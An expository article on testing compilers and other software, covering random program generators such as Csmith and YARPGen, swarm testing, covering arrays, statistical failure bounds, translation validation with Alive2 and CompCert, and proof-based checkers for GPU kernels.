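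Immunity also complicates comparisons between generators. *A New Compiler Fuzzing Paper*, a post on Regehr's blog, discusses a rival tool that found many more bugs than Csmith in a 12-hour run. In the comments, Regehr noted that the comparison wasn't quite fair because the compilers had had several years to become immune to Csmith. The post mainly credits the tool's way of avoiding undefined behaviour, which doesn't use Csmith's safety checks and so allows arithmetic that Csmith can't generate. It adds that any new generator is likely to find bugs that Csmith can't, because writing one involves "a hundred little choices", such as how large to make a function, and nobody knows in advance which of them affect the bugs it can find. A new generator that makes these choices differently can therefore find new bugs without being better overall.

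### Whether the bugs matter to real programs

The bugs that generated programs expose may never affect anyone if those programs look so little like the ones people write. Derek Jones, who spent years working on compilers, made this case in *How useful are automatically generated compiler tests?* on the blog Shape of Code. His measurements showed that generated code differs greatly from human code, and he argued that it therefore exercises parts of the compiler that human code rarely uses. The large companies that employ GCC and LLVM developers pay for most of the work of fixing the resulting bugs, and they want to help users. Jones said he had no experimental evidence for his view of the bugs.

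Marcozzi and colleagues selected 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. Test generators had found 27 of them, users compiling their own code had reported 10, and a formal verification tool called Alive had found the other 8. The researchers measured the effect of each bug on 309 software packages from the Debian operating system, which total about 10 million lines of code and include the Apache web server. The work took about five months of machine time.

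They followed each bug through three stages. They first compiled every package with a version of LLVM that gave one warning when it reached the corrected code and a second when the old code might have made its mistake there. Next, they compiled the package with the compilers from just before and just after the fix and compared the two compiled versions function by function. If these differed, they ran the package's own test suite on both versions, and for some bugs they also examined the differences by hand.

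| Bugs found by | Bugs | Package builds | Faulty code reached | Fault possibly triggered | Compiled program changed | Failures in package tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | 27 | 8,284 | 5,804 (70%) | 2,283 (28%) | 477 (6%) | 1 |
| Users | 10 | 3,070 | 1,990 (65%) | 593 (19%) | 56 (2%) | 1 |
| Formal verification | 8 | 2,472 | 1,059 (43%) | 327 (13%) | 172 (7%) | 0 |

Twelve of the 27 generator-found bugs changed at least one compiled package, compared with 2 of the 10 user-reported bugs. Ten of those twelve each altered fewer than one function in a thousand.

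The failure from a generator-found bug was in zsh, a command-line shell. The compiler had moved an assignment out of a loop, which made the shell reject a valid expression. The user-reported bug broke LevelDB, a database, by making a function return a directory name instead of a file name. Marcozzi and colleagues were surprised to see so few failures, so they added SQLite, a database with an unusually thorough test suite. They found one more failure from a generator-found bug, but it was in the test code rather than in SQLite itself. The test code computed the remainder of 232 divided by 78 as 254 instead of 76.

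They concluded that miscompilation bugs in a mature compiler seldom affect real software, and that bugs found by generators matter at least as much as those reported by users. They suggested that developers have already fixed the bugs that common code triggers, leaving only corner cases that are no more common in real code than in artificial code. If so, users' programs, too, had largely stopped exposing bugs in LLVM.

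The averages depend heavily on a few bugs. Two of the generator-found bugs account for 329 of the 477 changed packages, and one user-reported bug accounts for 52 of the 56. The column for triggered faults also favours the generators, because Marcozzi and colleagues could write an exact warning condition for only 5 of the 27 generator-found bugs, against 4 of the 10 from users, and the other warnings include false alarms. Comparing the compiled programs avoids this problem, though some of the changes are harmless. In one case they examined all 52 altered functions and thought that none could fail.

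Marcozzi and colleagues list other limits. Test suites are a weak stand-in for real use, and in the 39 packages where the researchers could measure coverage, the median suite executed 47% of the program's statements. About 13% of the test runs crashed for unrelated reasons. The study covers one mature compiler at ordinary settings, and a younger compiler might have more damaging bugs. It also leaves out security, although an attacker can deliberately write code that triggers a known miscompilation. Other researchers had already built a demonstration backdoor from one of the 45 bugs. Every user-reported bug had by definition affected at least one real program, so the study compares how widely the bugs affected other programs, not whether they ever did harm.

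To Jones, the results at first seemed to show that he was "not only wrong" but had the effect backwards, since the generator-found bugs triggered more often. He then tested whether chance could explain the gap by pooling the ten user-reported bugs with the ten from Csmith and splitting them at random into two groups. A total as low as the users' 593 came up 18% of the time. With ten bugs from another family of generators in place of Csmith's, the figure was 12%. The data therefore don't show that generator-found bugs trigger more often than user-reported ones, nor do they support his original claim that they trigger less often.

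By 2011, application developers had independently rediscovered and reported at least eight of the miscompilation bugs that Csmith had found. They also rediscovered about 10% of the LLVM bugs that YARPGen found, in projects including SQLite, Chromium and LibreOffice, but only one of its 83 GCC bugs. Compiler bugs in general do affect working programmers, and *Understanding Compiler Bugs in Real Development* collected 644 code changes whose descriptions link to a compiler bug report.

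### Starting from real code

The Debian results also show that natural inputs can be poor at finding faults. The test suites of 309 packages exposed only two of the 45 bugs, all of which were real. Li and colleagues cite this as a reason not to test compilers directly on real programs, and they give two other reasons. Real programs often contain undefined behaviour, which makes a disagreement between compilers meaningless. When a large application fails, someone also has to reduce it to a few lines before a compiler developer can diagnose the problem. Several methods therefore start with real code and alter it.

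*Equivalence modulo inputs* starts with a program and one input. The tester runs the program, records which statements it never executes on that input, and makes variants by deleting some of them at random. The compiler has to produce code that works for every input, so the deletions can change which optimizations it applies. Each variant must still give the same result as the original on the chosen input, and if it doesn't, the compiler has a bug. The method needs only one compiler, and by 2019 it had found more than 1,600 bugs in GCC and LLVM, about 550 of them miscompilations, according to Marcozzi and colleagues. The starting program can be a real application, but it is often generated by Csmith, and the variants then share many of Csmith's limits. The method's inventors found inconsistent results when they started from real applications, but they could not reduce these cases to small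 examples.

Creal, a tool built by Li and colleagues, inserts real code into generated programs. They extracted more than 51,000 functions from 146 open-source projects, including Linux and Git, and recorded what each function returns for certain inputs. Suppose a Csmith program uses a variable d whose value is always 0 at a particular point in the program. A function from FreeBSD writes a number as text and returns how many digits it has, so for 48 it returns 2. Creal can replace d with a call to that function on 48, minus 2. The program still computes the same result, but it now contains a loop that a human wrote. When Li and colleagues made this change, the program printed 13368 instead of 1 after GCC optimized it. The bug disappeared when they removed any one of several expressions from the loop, so it depended on how those expressions interacted.

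Testing with Creal led to 132 bug reports for GCC and LLVM in nine months. Developers confirmed 121 of the bugs and had fixed 97 when the paper appeared. Most of the bugs were miscompilations. Creal also leaves out some kinds of code, because the functions it injects cannot call other functions or have side effects such as writing to a file.

Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, enlarged the supply by having a language model rewrite real functions into a form that a similar tool, LegoFuzz, could use. This produced more than half a million functions, averaging about 30 lines, which exposed no interesting bugs on their own. LegoFuzz then linked them into programs of up to tens of thousands of lines, in which functions called one another and shared variables. These programs exposed 66 bugs, including 30 miscompilations. An earlier tool, Fuzz4All, has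 a model write whole test programs. These average 18 lines, only 37% of them are valid C, and they have revealed no miscompilations in C compilers. Code derived from real functions seems to help, but mainly when a generator combines it in ways that its authors never did.

### Claude's C Compiler

Marcozzi and colleagues warned that a less mature compiler might give different results. Claude's C Compiler, which Anthropic's model Claude wrote in early 2026, is an example. Anthropic reported that it built large real programs, including the Linux kernel, and passed 99% of GCC's torture tests, a suite of small programs designed to catch compiler faults. But when someone tried it on generated programs, it miscompiled 14 of 101 from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen.

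Regehr (2026) followed this up by running the first version of YARPGen on the compiler, cutting each failing program down to a few lines, and having OpenAI's coding agent Codex fix the bug. Ten of the 11 bugs that Codex fixed involved the sign or width of integers. For example, one of the short programs divided 3,357,492,005 by 3, and the first number fits in 32 bits only if the compiler treats it as unsigned (never negative). Such bugs can stay hidden in everyday use because signed and unsigned integers behave alike when the numbers are small and positive, but generators that favour extreme values trigger them quickly.

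After the 11 fixes, about 200,000 YARPGen programs ran without a miscompilation. So did about 200,000 Csmith programs, even though Regehr had used only YARPGen to find the bugs. By the rule of three, the compiler's miscompilation rate on programs from each generator is now below about 1.5 in 100,000. Regehr had not taken this for granted, since the compiler could have been hopelessly specialized to the tests Claude used while writing it.

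He was still sure that it had more bugs in the parts of C that the two generators don't produce. He described the 11 as surface-level mistakes that someone might make after reading the C standard carelessly, and did not think his group had ever found one like them in GCC. Most of the bugs that generators find in mature compilers are in the optimizer. Claude's C Compiler barely optimizes, so its clean run is much less of an achievement than LLVM's.

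### Auditing a generator

The same checks apply to any generator, whether it produces C programs, numerical data or prompts for a language model.

1. List the features it never produces. Start with the documentation, then search a few thousand of its outputs, since the documentation may be out of date. Count how many natural inputs contain each missing feature. A clean run says nothing about how the candidate handles that feature.

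2. Look for choices that never vary. Csmith's constant loop limits and arithmetic checks are easy to overlook in a single program, because each is perfectly legal C. They stand out in a comparison of many generated programs with many real ones.

3. Compare sizes. If natural inputs are much longer than generated ones, they probably contain combinations that the generator can't produce. Try several sizes, as Yang and colleagues did, because the most convenient one may not find the most faults.

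4. Find out what the test script throws away. About 10% of Csmith programs appear never to finish, and testers drop them after a time limit. If the discarded inputs have something in common, the tests don't cover it.

5. Ask how long developers have used the generator on this system, and whether they fixed what it found. A clean run from a generator that is new to the system is stronger evidence than one from a generator that the developers run every night. If the system has a long history with one generator, add another that works differently.

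6. Run the generator on old versions with known faults, including some that users reported, and record how long it takes to find each one. If it misses most of them, a clean run on the new version means little. Even a good generator will miss some, as YARPGen did when it failed to reproduce 13 of its own 22 crashes in three days.

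## Calculating whether a generator will miss an interaction

An interaction occurs only when several features appear together, so checking that a generator produces each one separately isn't enough. A generator can miss an interaction in four ways. It may never produce one of the features, or it may produce them only separately although they occur together in real use. It may nearly always add another feature that prevents the failure. Or its test cases may lack the history, length or environment that the failure needs. Testers can often estimate the chance of a miss with a few lines of arithmetic.

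### Missing features

If a failure depends on a feature that a generator never produces, no number of tests will expose it. The original Csmith, for example, could not find bugs that required floating-point code. A missing feature can also just make a failure rarer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment on tools that compile programs for zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The researchers switched off arrays and two other language features in their generators. This made one bug unreachable for one generator, although that generator had also failed to find the bug again with all its features on. Another generator still found a second bug reliably, but the median time rose from 45 minutes to almost eight hours.

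*Agentic Evolution of SQL Test Generators* (2026) describes a direct way to check whether a database test generator can produce a particular statement. The tool, Gungnir, records the setup and choices that should lead the generator to that statement, then replays them. If the replay fails, coding agents use the error to extend the generator's source code. A tester could apply the same check to a sample of natural inputs.

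### Features that occur together

Suppose a program that reads spreadsheet files fails when a file has semicolons between its columns, Windows line endings and an invisible marker at the start that identifies the text encoding. A generator that gives each feature to 1 file in 100, independently, combines all three in

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

of its files. The chance that 10,000 generated files all lack the combination is

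(1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

In real use the features aren't independent, because one spreadsheet program may write all three whenever it exports a table. If 1 natural file in 1,000 has the combination, the chance that 3,000 randomly chosen natural files all lack it is

(1 − 1/1,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The generator would need about 3 million files to do as well.

One remedy is to generate features in groups. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) describes a compiler tester that collects features from past bug reports and uses a language model to group those that fit together and then write programs containing a whole group. The tester found 122 bugs in GCC and LLVM, and developers have confirmed 106 of them.

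### Features that hide a failure

*Swarm Testing* (Groce, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a stack, a list that a program adds items to ("push") and removes items from ("pop"). The stack crashes if it holds more than 32 items. When a generator picks push and pop with equal probability, the pops keep the stack short, and only about 1 test in 370,000 causes the crash. If the generator instead decides at the start of each test which operations to allow, a third of the tests contain only pushes, and about 1 test in 16 causes the crash.

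This is the idea behind *swarm testing*. The tester makes many configurations of the generator, tossing a coin for each feature to decide whether a configuration includes it. Regehr points out in *Better Random Testing by Leaving Features Out* that many generators already have switches for turning features on and off, so the method takes little extra work.

Groce and colleagues used Csmith to test 17 versions of five C compilers. For a week, one machine ran Csmith with every feature allowed, while an identical machine ran it with 1,000 random configurations of 19 features. They counted two crashes of the same compiler as distinct if the error messages differed.

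| | All features allowed | Swarm testing |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 47,477 | 66,699 |
| Programs that crashed a compiler | 22,691 | 15,851 |
| Distinct crashes | 73 | 104 |

Swarm testing caused fewer crashes in total but 42% more distinct ones. Swarm testing alone found 47 distinct crashes, and the standard setting alone found 16. Part of the advantage came from speed, since programs with fewer features take less time to generate and compile, but swarm testing still found more distinct crashes after the researchers allowed for this. The experiment counted only crashes, so it doesn't show whether swarm testing also finds more miscompilations.

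The researchers had enough data on 54 of the crashes to see which features mattered, and 42 of those crashes became more likely when some feature was absent. For example, one version of LLVM's C compiler crashed on certain tightly packed records. Including bitfields (record members only a few bits wide) made the crash less likely, because the compiler then bypassed the faulty function. Pointers made a third of the crashes more likely and 41% of them less likely. The researchers had reported 400 compiler bugs, but that experience had not helped them predict which features would matter most.

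A frequent failure can also hide a rare one. Groce, Zhang and colleagues found in *Help, Help, I’m Being Suppressed!* that one kind of assignment made 11 failures of Mozilla's JavaScript engine less likely. These assignments seem to have had no direct connection with the 11 failures, but they often made the engine fail in one of three common ways before a rarer failure could occur. A tester who finds a common fault should therefore fix it and rerun the tests before drawing conclusions about rare ones.

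Swarm testing has a cost when a failure needs many features at once. A random configuration includes all of k given features with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the chance that none of n configurations includes them all is

(1 − 1/2ᵏ)ⁿ

If each configuration allows each feature independently with probability 1/2, the chance that a given set of five features is never allowed together in 100 configurations is about 4%. For seven features and 64 configurations, it is about 61%. Groce and colleagues suggest adding the configuration that allows every feature if this is a concern.

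### History, length and environment

Groce and colleagues also describe a file system that crashes after a program opens 64 files without closing any. Tests of 50 operations can't reach this fault in any configuration. Similarly, a server that fails after 100,000 requests will pass any number of tests that each restart it and send one request. A fault in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code occurred only if a session had been idle.

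When a failure depends on the session's history, the input is the whole session, including the waiting time and everything that came before the failure. The n in the rule of three then counts sessions rather than requests, so a million requests sent in ten long sessions count as only ten draws.

Cavezza, Pietrantuono and colleagues experimented with user-reported MySQL failures and showed that the environment in which MySQL runs can also determine whether a failure recurs. Tests that always run on a freshly installed, otherwise idle machine sample only one such environment.

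### When the generator does better

The same calculation can show that generated programs are more likely than natural ones to expose a failure. In *Help, Help, I'm Being Suppressed!*, Groce and colleagues explain that Csmith's programs contain infinite loops and tangled control flow that compilers seldom process, which is part of what makes the programs effective tests. Suppose a miscompilation needs both an infinite loop and a jump into the middle of another loop. If 1 generated program in 10 has this combination, a sample of 30 has only about a 4% chance of missing it. If 1 natural program in 100,000 has it, a sample of 3,000 has a 97% chance of missing it. A failure this rare can still matter, since a service that compiles a million natural programs a day would miscompile about ten of them.

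### Carrying a synthetic result over to real use

Let P(x) be the probability that the generator produces input x, and Q(x) the probability that x arises in real use. Suppose no input is more than M times as likely in real use as under the generator:

Q(x) ≤ M · P(x) for every x

The synthetic failure rate p is the sum of P(x) over the set F of failing inputs, and the real failure rate q is the sum of Q(x) over the same set. Adding up the inequality over F gives

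q ≤ M · p

If n independent tests all pass, the rule of three bounds p at about 3/n, and therefore the real failure rate at about 3M/n.

In the spreadsheet example, files with all three features are 1,000 times as common in real use as under the generator, so M is at least 1,000. If 10,000 tests all pass, the upper bound on the failure rate in real use is therefore 30% at best. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take at least 3 million passing tests.

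If the generator can't produce some real input, P(x) is zero there and M is infinite. A weaker bound is still possible. If such inputs make up a share u of real use and M holds for all the others, the real failure rate is at most

u + 3M/n

For a C generator that never produces strings, u is close to 1, because most real C programs use strings. Test runs without failures therefore give no useful bound on the failure rate for C programs in general, though they may give one for programs without strings.

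M is hard to estimate for programs and text because long inputs almost never repeat, so we can't estimate the probability of any particular one, even from a large sample. If the generator is a language model, we can compute the probability of each text it generates, but not how likely users are to write that text. Small differences in token probabilities also multiply over a long text. If each of a text's 1,000 tokens is 10% more likely in real use than under the generator, the whole text is 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴¹, times as likely.

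M can be too large to be useful even when both distributions are known. A generator that draws two 64-bit operands at random produces any given pair with probability 1/2¹²⁸. Pratt's bruised integers form about 10,000 pairs. If real use consisted of those pairs, each pair would have a probability of about 1/10,000, and M would be about 3 × 10³⁴.

Testers can get a more useful figure by comparing classes of input. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, do this for the systems that shut down nuclear reactors, where each class is a type of incident. If class i makes up a share wᵢ of real use and passes all of its nᵢ tests, the bound with 95% confidence is

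3 × the largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ

In their example, 3,000 clean tests cover five classes, and the rarest class gets six of them, or 0.2%. If real use has the same mix, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the rarest class actually makes up 10.2% of real use, it is 51 times as common as in the tests, and the formula raises the bound to 5.1%. This is slightly pessimistic. After six clean tests, the failure rate within the class could still be as high as 39%, so the exact bound is 39% of 10.2%, or 4.0%. With 300 more clean tests of that class, the bound falls to 0.22%. Extra tests are therefore most valuable in classes that are rare in the test suite but might be common in real use.

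The formula assumes that a class fails as often in real use as in the tests. This assumption is risky if the tester defines the classes by single features. Suppose each of the three spreadsheet features appears in 1 natural file in 100, the same rate as under the generator. Comparing the features one at a time would suggest that M is 1, when it is at least 1,000. The tester also has to compare how often combinations of features occur.

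### Covering arrays

Testers can also put the combinations into the tests on purpose. A *t-way covering array* is a set of tests in which, for any t factors, every combination of their values appears at least once. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, give an example with three switches:

| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
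|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

For any two switches, the four tests include all four combinations of on and off. They would still miss a failure that needs all three switches on, and covering every three-way combination would take all eight possible tests. With more factors, a smaller share of the possible settings needs testing, because each test covers many combinations at once. With 34 switches there are 17 billion settings, but 33 tests cover all the three-way combinations. If the spreadsheet generator had 34 features to switch on and off, 33 well-chosen files would be certain to include the combination that 10,000 random files miss 99% of the time.

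The number of tests needed to cover all t-way combinations grows slowly with the number of factors, but steeply with t and the number of values per factor. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), estimate that covering all four-way combinations of 20 factors with 10 values each may take 20,000 tests.

A test can include the combination of features that causes a failure and still pass, because another feature in the test may prevent the failure. A failure that needs three features on and a fourth off is a four-factor interaction, so a three-way covering array can miss it. *Swarm Testing* also reports that, on a file system for flash memory, configurations from a five-way covering array performed about as well as configurations chosen by coin tosses. This is unsurprising, since a large set of random configurations covers most small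 combinations.

### How many factors real failures involve

The choice of t depends on how many factors must coincide to cause a failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted these factors in 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared the results with earlier counts for other software. The 2010 guide adds counts for network security products. The table shows the share of failures that needed no more than the given number of factors.

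| Factors | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Testing all pairs, the most popular form of the method, would have been guaranteed to find only 62% to 97% of these failures. Bach had already complained about the hype around pairwise testing in *Pairwise Testing* (2006). NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the overall pattern the "interaction rule". It recommends covering four-way to six-way combinations but notes that this can't guarantee finding every defect. *A Variability Fault Localization Approach for Software Product Lines* (2021) cites a similar result for configurable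 software, in which 41 of 98 real bugs involved one feature and the other 57 involved two to five.

These counts include only failures that somebody noticed and described well enough to analyse. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls qualified, and the others may well have been more complicated. *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* reports that bugs that are hard to reproduce tend to need more factors. Some of the high counts may be too high, however, because the researchers counted a condition as necessary when a browser or server report was unclear. Kuhn told LogiGear Magazine (*D. Richard Kuhn*) that he had not seen a failure with more than six factors, but that this didn't mean there were none.

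Kuhn, Kacker and Lei also suggest that testing and use remove the simple failures first, so the failures left in a mature system take more factors to trigger. Their evidence is mixed. The medical devices and the network security products were both already in use, but one or two factors triggered 97% of the failures in the devices, compared with 62% in the security products.

The number of factors also depends on how the tester describes the input. If the factors are the numerator and the divisor, the Pentium fault involves only two, but each has an enormous number of possible values. If the factors are single bits, the fault involves more than six, because the divisor alone must have six ones in a row after certain opening bits. A text prompt has no ready-made list of factors. NIST advises testers to invent some, such as the text's length or whether it contains quotation marks, but an array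 can't cover a property the tester didn't think of. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo add that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events.

*TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing assumes most failures need only a few factors. Researchers have applied the method to neural networks, and Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how well it works on models that answer questions about images. They altered each image in 20 ways (five types of change, such as blur, at four strengths) and each question in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors, then tested all 400 combinations. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL still answered "Black" after either a slight blur to the image or a few misread letters in the question, but answered "Brown" after both.

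Among the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly after each change on its own, 26% to 29% failed under at least one combination of changes. Random variation explains little of this, since about 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran them. A pairwise covering array of 25 tests found only 53% to 57% of the affected questions. The failures involve only four factors (the type and strength of each change), but covering every four-way combination requires running all 400 tests on every question. Testing the strongest changes first found 65% to 68% of the affected questions in 25 tests, and testing first the combinations that had most often caused other models to fail found about 80%.

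## Proving equivalence one program at a time

A covering array combines only the values that a tester lists, but a proof can cover every value that an input can take. For compilers, the most widely applicable kind of proof is *translation validation*, which Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced in 1998. A checker compares one program with its compiled version and tries to prove that the two have the same meaning, rather than that the compiler is correct for all programs. The proof covers all the data that the program might read, but somebody still has to choose which programs to check.

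### From two programs to a formula

Consider again LLVM's rewrite of (x − 1) − y as ~y + x. Two 32-bit integers have 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of values, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. A checker instead asks an *SMT solver*, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, to find a counterexample:

(x − 1) − y ≠ ~y + x

Arithmetic here wraps around at 2³². Flipping the bits of y, written ~y, gives −y − 1, so both sides equal x − y − 1. The solver therefore finds no values that satisfy the formula, which proves the rewrite correct for every x and y.

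The formula becomes more complicated when the source program allows several results. LLVM has a special undefined value, mostly for memory that a program reads before storing anything there, and each use of it may give a different number. Suppose a compiler replaces 2 × x with x + x. The two agree for every ordinary number. If x is undefined, however, the original can produce only even numbers, while the new version uses x twice and might add 0 to 1. The solver has to look for a result that the new version can produce and the original can't:

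there are a and b such that, for every c, a + b ≠ 2 × c

The values a = 0 and b = 1 satisfy this, so the checker rejects the rewrite. In the earlier notation, T(x) is not a subset of S(x). In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr use this refinement test for LLVM instead of strict equality.

Loops are harder because they can run any number of times. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) gives the example of a loop that stores g × i + 3 at position i of an array. The compiler avoids the multiplication by keeping a running value r, which starts at 3 and grows by g on each pass. The checker has to find the link between the two loops, r = g × i + 3. This holds at the start, when i is 0. If it holds on one pass, it also holds on the next, because r + g = g × (i + 1) + 3. By induction, the two loops store the same values however long they run.

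Necula's prototype inferred such links without help from the compiler, GCC, as GCC compiled the Linux kernel and its own source code. The prototype made compilation four times slower. For some optimizations, it raised false alarms on about 10% of functions because it couldn't verify changes that were correct.

### Alive2

Alive, the verification tool that found eight of the 45 bugs in the Debian study, can prove a rewrite rule correct for every program it applies to with a single proof. But somebody first has to translate the rule into Alive's language, which is difficult for complex optimizations, and Kang, Kim and colleagues (2018) note that Alive doesn't support loops. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes Alive's successor, which checks what the compiler did to a particular function. It compares the function before and after LLVM optimizes it, and either proves the change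 correct, finds a counterexample or gives up.

Alive2 copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times and ignores any longer run. It doesn't look for a link between the loops before and after optimization. Two copies can be enough for optimizations that leave loops alone. Other optimizations combine 32 passes of the old loop into one pass of the new one, so covering two new passes takes 64 copies. Alive2 misses any fault that needs more passes than the limit, but raising the limit makes more proofs run out of time or memory.

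Lopes and colleagues first ran Alive2 on about 36,000 small functions from LLVM's own test suite. These tests seldom fail, because they only check whether the compiler's output matches an expected pattern. Alive2 reported 121 violations. Fifteen came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail in such a setup, and at least 61 of the other 106 involved undefined or similar invalid values. The researchers reported 47 new bugs, and LLVM had fixed 28 of them by the time the paper appeared. The test programs already existed, so the gain came entirely from a stricter check. A later tool, alive-mutate, makes random changes to LLVM's hand-written tests and uses Alive2 to check how the compiler optimizes each variant.

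The results on complete applications were much less conclusive. Alive2 tried to check about 24,400 changes that LLVM's optimizer made to functions while compiling five programs, including gzip and SQLite.

| Result | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| Proved correct | 22% |
| Violation found | 0.3% |
| Out of time or memory | 24% |
| Unsupported feature | 53% |

Most of the 84 violations came from one faulty rewrite, which replaced "if x then y, otherwise false" with "x and y". The two expressions differ only when x is false and y is invalid. The researchers would have found more violations if they hadn't already spent over a year getting LLVM's bugs fixed.

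Lopes and colleagues also tested Alive2 on 36 known LLVM bugs, chosen at random from other people's reports, and it found 29. Of the seven it missed, one involved an infinite loop, one needed about 65,000 passes, and five involved function calls that changed local variables, which Alive2 assumed couldn't happen. Alive2 also stops before LLVM produces machine code. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, by Berger, Briles and colleagues, extends the approach to the stage that generates code for 64-bit Arm processors.

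### CompCert

CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has a machine-checked proof that applies to every program it compiles, so nobody has to choose which programs to check. But the proof covers only part of the compiler. Using Csmith, Yang and colleagues found six miscompilations in CompCert's front end, which the proof didn't cover at the time. Two further bugs arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor didn't limit the size of a number inside an instruction. After about six years of processor time, Yang's team had found no miscompilations in the proved optimizer, although every other compiler they tested had optimizer bugs.

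This is strong evidence for proof, but few projects can do the same. LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of code and changes constantly, and Lopes and colleagues think proving all of it correct is impractical. Translation validation instead works on the compiler people already use.

### GPU kernels

A GPU *kernel* is a function that thousands of threads run at once on a graphics processor. Programmers keep rewriting the same few dozen operations, such as matrix multiplication, for new chips and number formats. The new version often adds numbers in a different order, so testers must allow a tolerance when comparing outputs. Three checkers published in 2026 avoid the tolerance by proving that two kernels compute the same function on exact real numbers. All three assume fixed sizes for the input arrays, or *tensors*.

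| | Volta | RACER | RESOLVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | The first block of threads in each kernel | All the outputs that the user lists | Simplified versions of both kernels |
| Concurrency | Proves that no schedule changes the result | Reports conflicts and refuses patterns it can't model | Tests whether timing changes the result |
| Examples of what it can't handle | Sorting, square roots | Memory addresses that depend on the data | Numerical approximations |

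Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, illustrate Volta with softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

Fast kernels first subtract the largest number, M, from every x:

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ − M) / Σ exp(xⱼ − M)

Volta runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers, which gives a formula for each output. It then reduces the formulas to a common form. The factor exp(−M) cancels, so the two formulas are equal.

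Volta also checks for *races*, in which two threads use the same memory in no guaranteed order and at least one of them writes to it. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if Volta finds no race or deadlock while running the threads in one order, every other order gives the same result. The proof assumes that the kernel's branches and memory addresses don't depend on the data, so it doesn't cover sorting, for example. Volta checked each matrix multiplication, convolution and attention kernel in the evaluation in under three minutes, including a convolution written by a language model and three matrix multiplications written by Claude Code. It rejected three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial because they relied on an implicit synchronization between threads that NVIDIA no longer guarantees.

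RACER handles a wider range of kernels, including ones that divide the work among blocks differently. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) evaluates the tool on 2,408 kernels from 41 collections of production code. The tool proved equivalence for 70.5% of them in at least one configuration and raised no warning in any other. It would not run on another 20.7%, mostly because they used features it doesn't model, and it flagged 8.2% for inspection. The study found 82 bugs, 76 of them new, in 23 libraries. Maintainers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 of the new ones.

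Exact arithmetic can catch bugs that tests with a tolerance miss. For example, a kernel in the FlagGems library stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is a variance and ε a tiny constant. To recover v later, it should compute 1/r² − ε, but it computes 1/r² + ε. The result is too large by 2ε, which is small enough to pass a test with a tolerance, but exact arithmetic shows that the two formulas differ. Vu and Tan estimate that even a tester who could try every possible tensor would catch only 47 of the 82 bugs by comparing outputs within a tolerance. Volta caught nine. Since RACER found all 82, these comparisons can't show how many bugs it missed.

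RESOLVE combines tests with a proof, which Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, carry out in three steps:

1. The tool delays some threads and checks whether the kernel's output changes.
2. An AI agent rewrites both kernels with as little concurrency as possible. The tool accepts a rewritten kernel only if it matches the original bit for bit on every test.
3. Agents translate the simple kernels into a verification language called Kuiper, write a specification from the reference alone, and prove that both kernels meet it.

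The proof therefore covers the translated kernels, and only tests connect them to the ones in use. The researchers tried this on AI-written kernels that had already passed the tests of KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks. Of 14 kernels that went through all three steps, 11 passed. Two used operations that Kuiper lacked, and one replaced an exponential with an approximation. The median kernel took 143 minutes. To check the first step, they had an agent add synchronization faults to other kernels, and the tool caught 92 of the 143 faults. Of the 51 it missed, 28 never changed the result, 20 involved threads too closely coupled for the tool to delay separately, and three were in code that never ran.

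Another option is to write the kernel in a verified language from the start. In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) had coding agents do this in Kuiper for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks. In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) reduce the work by proving a few output positions correct for all inputs. Their method exposed 600 faulty kernels among 6,988 that had passed tests.

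### What a proof leaves open

Functions that a checker can't decide limit what a tester can conclude from a random sample. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 functions at random from a company's code, and a checker proves that the compiler optimized all of them correctly. By the rule of three, the tester can be 95% confident that the compiler gets fewer than 0.1% of the company's functions wrong on any input. If the checker can't decide a share u of the sample, the upper bound can't be lower than u. In the Alive2 experiment on applications, u was more than three quarters. The tester could leave out the undecided functions, but the bound would then apply only to functions that the checker can decide.

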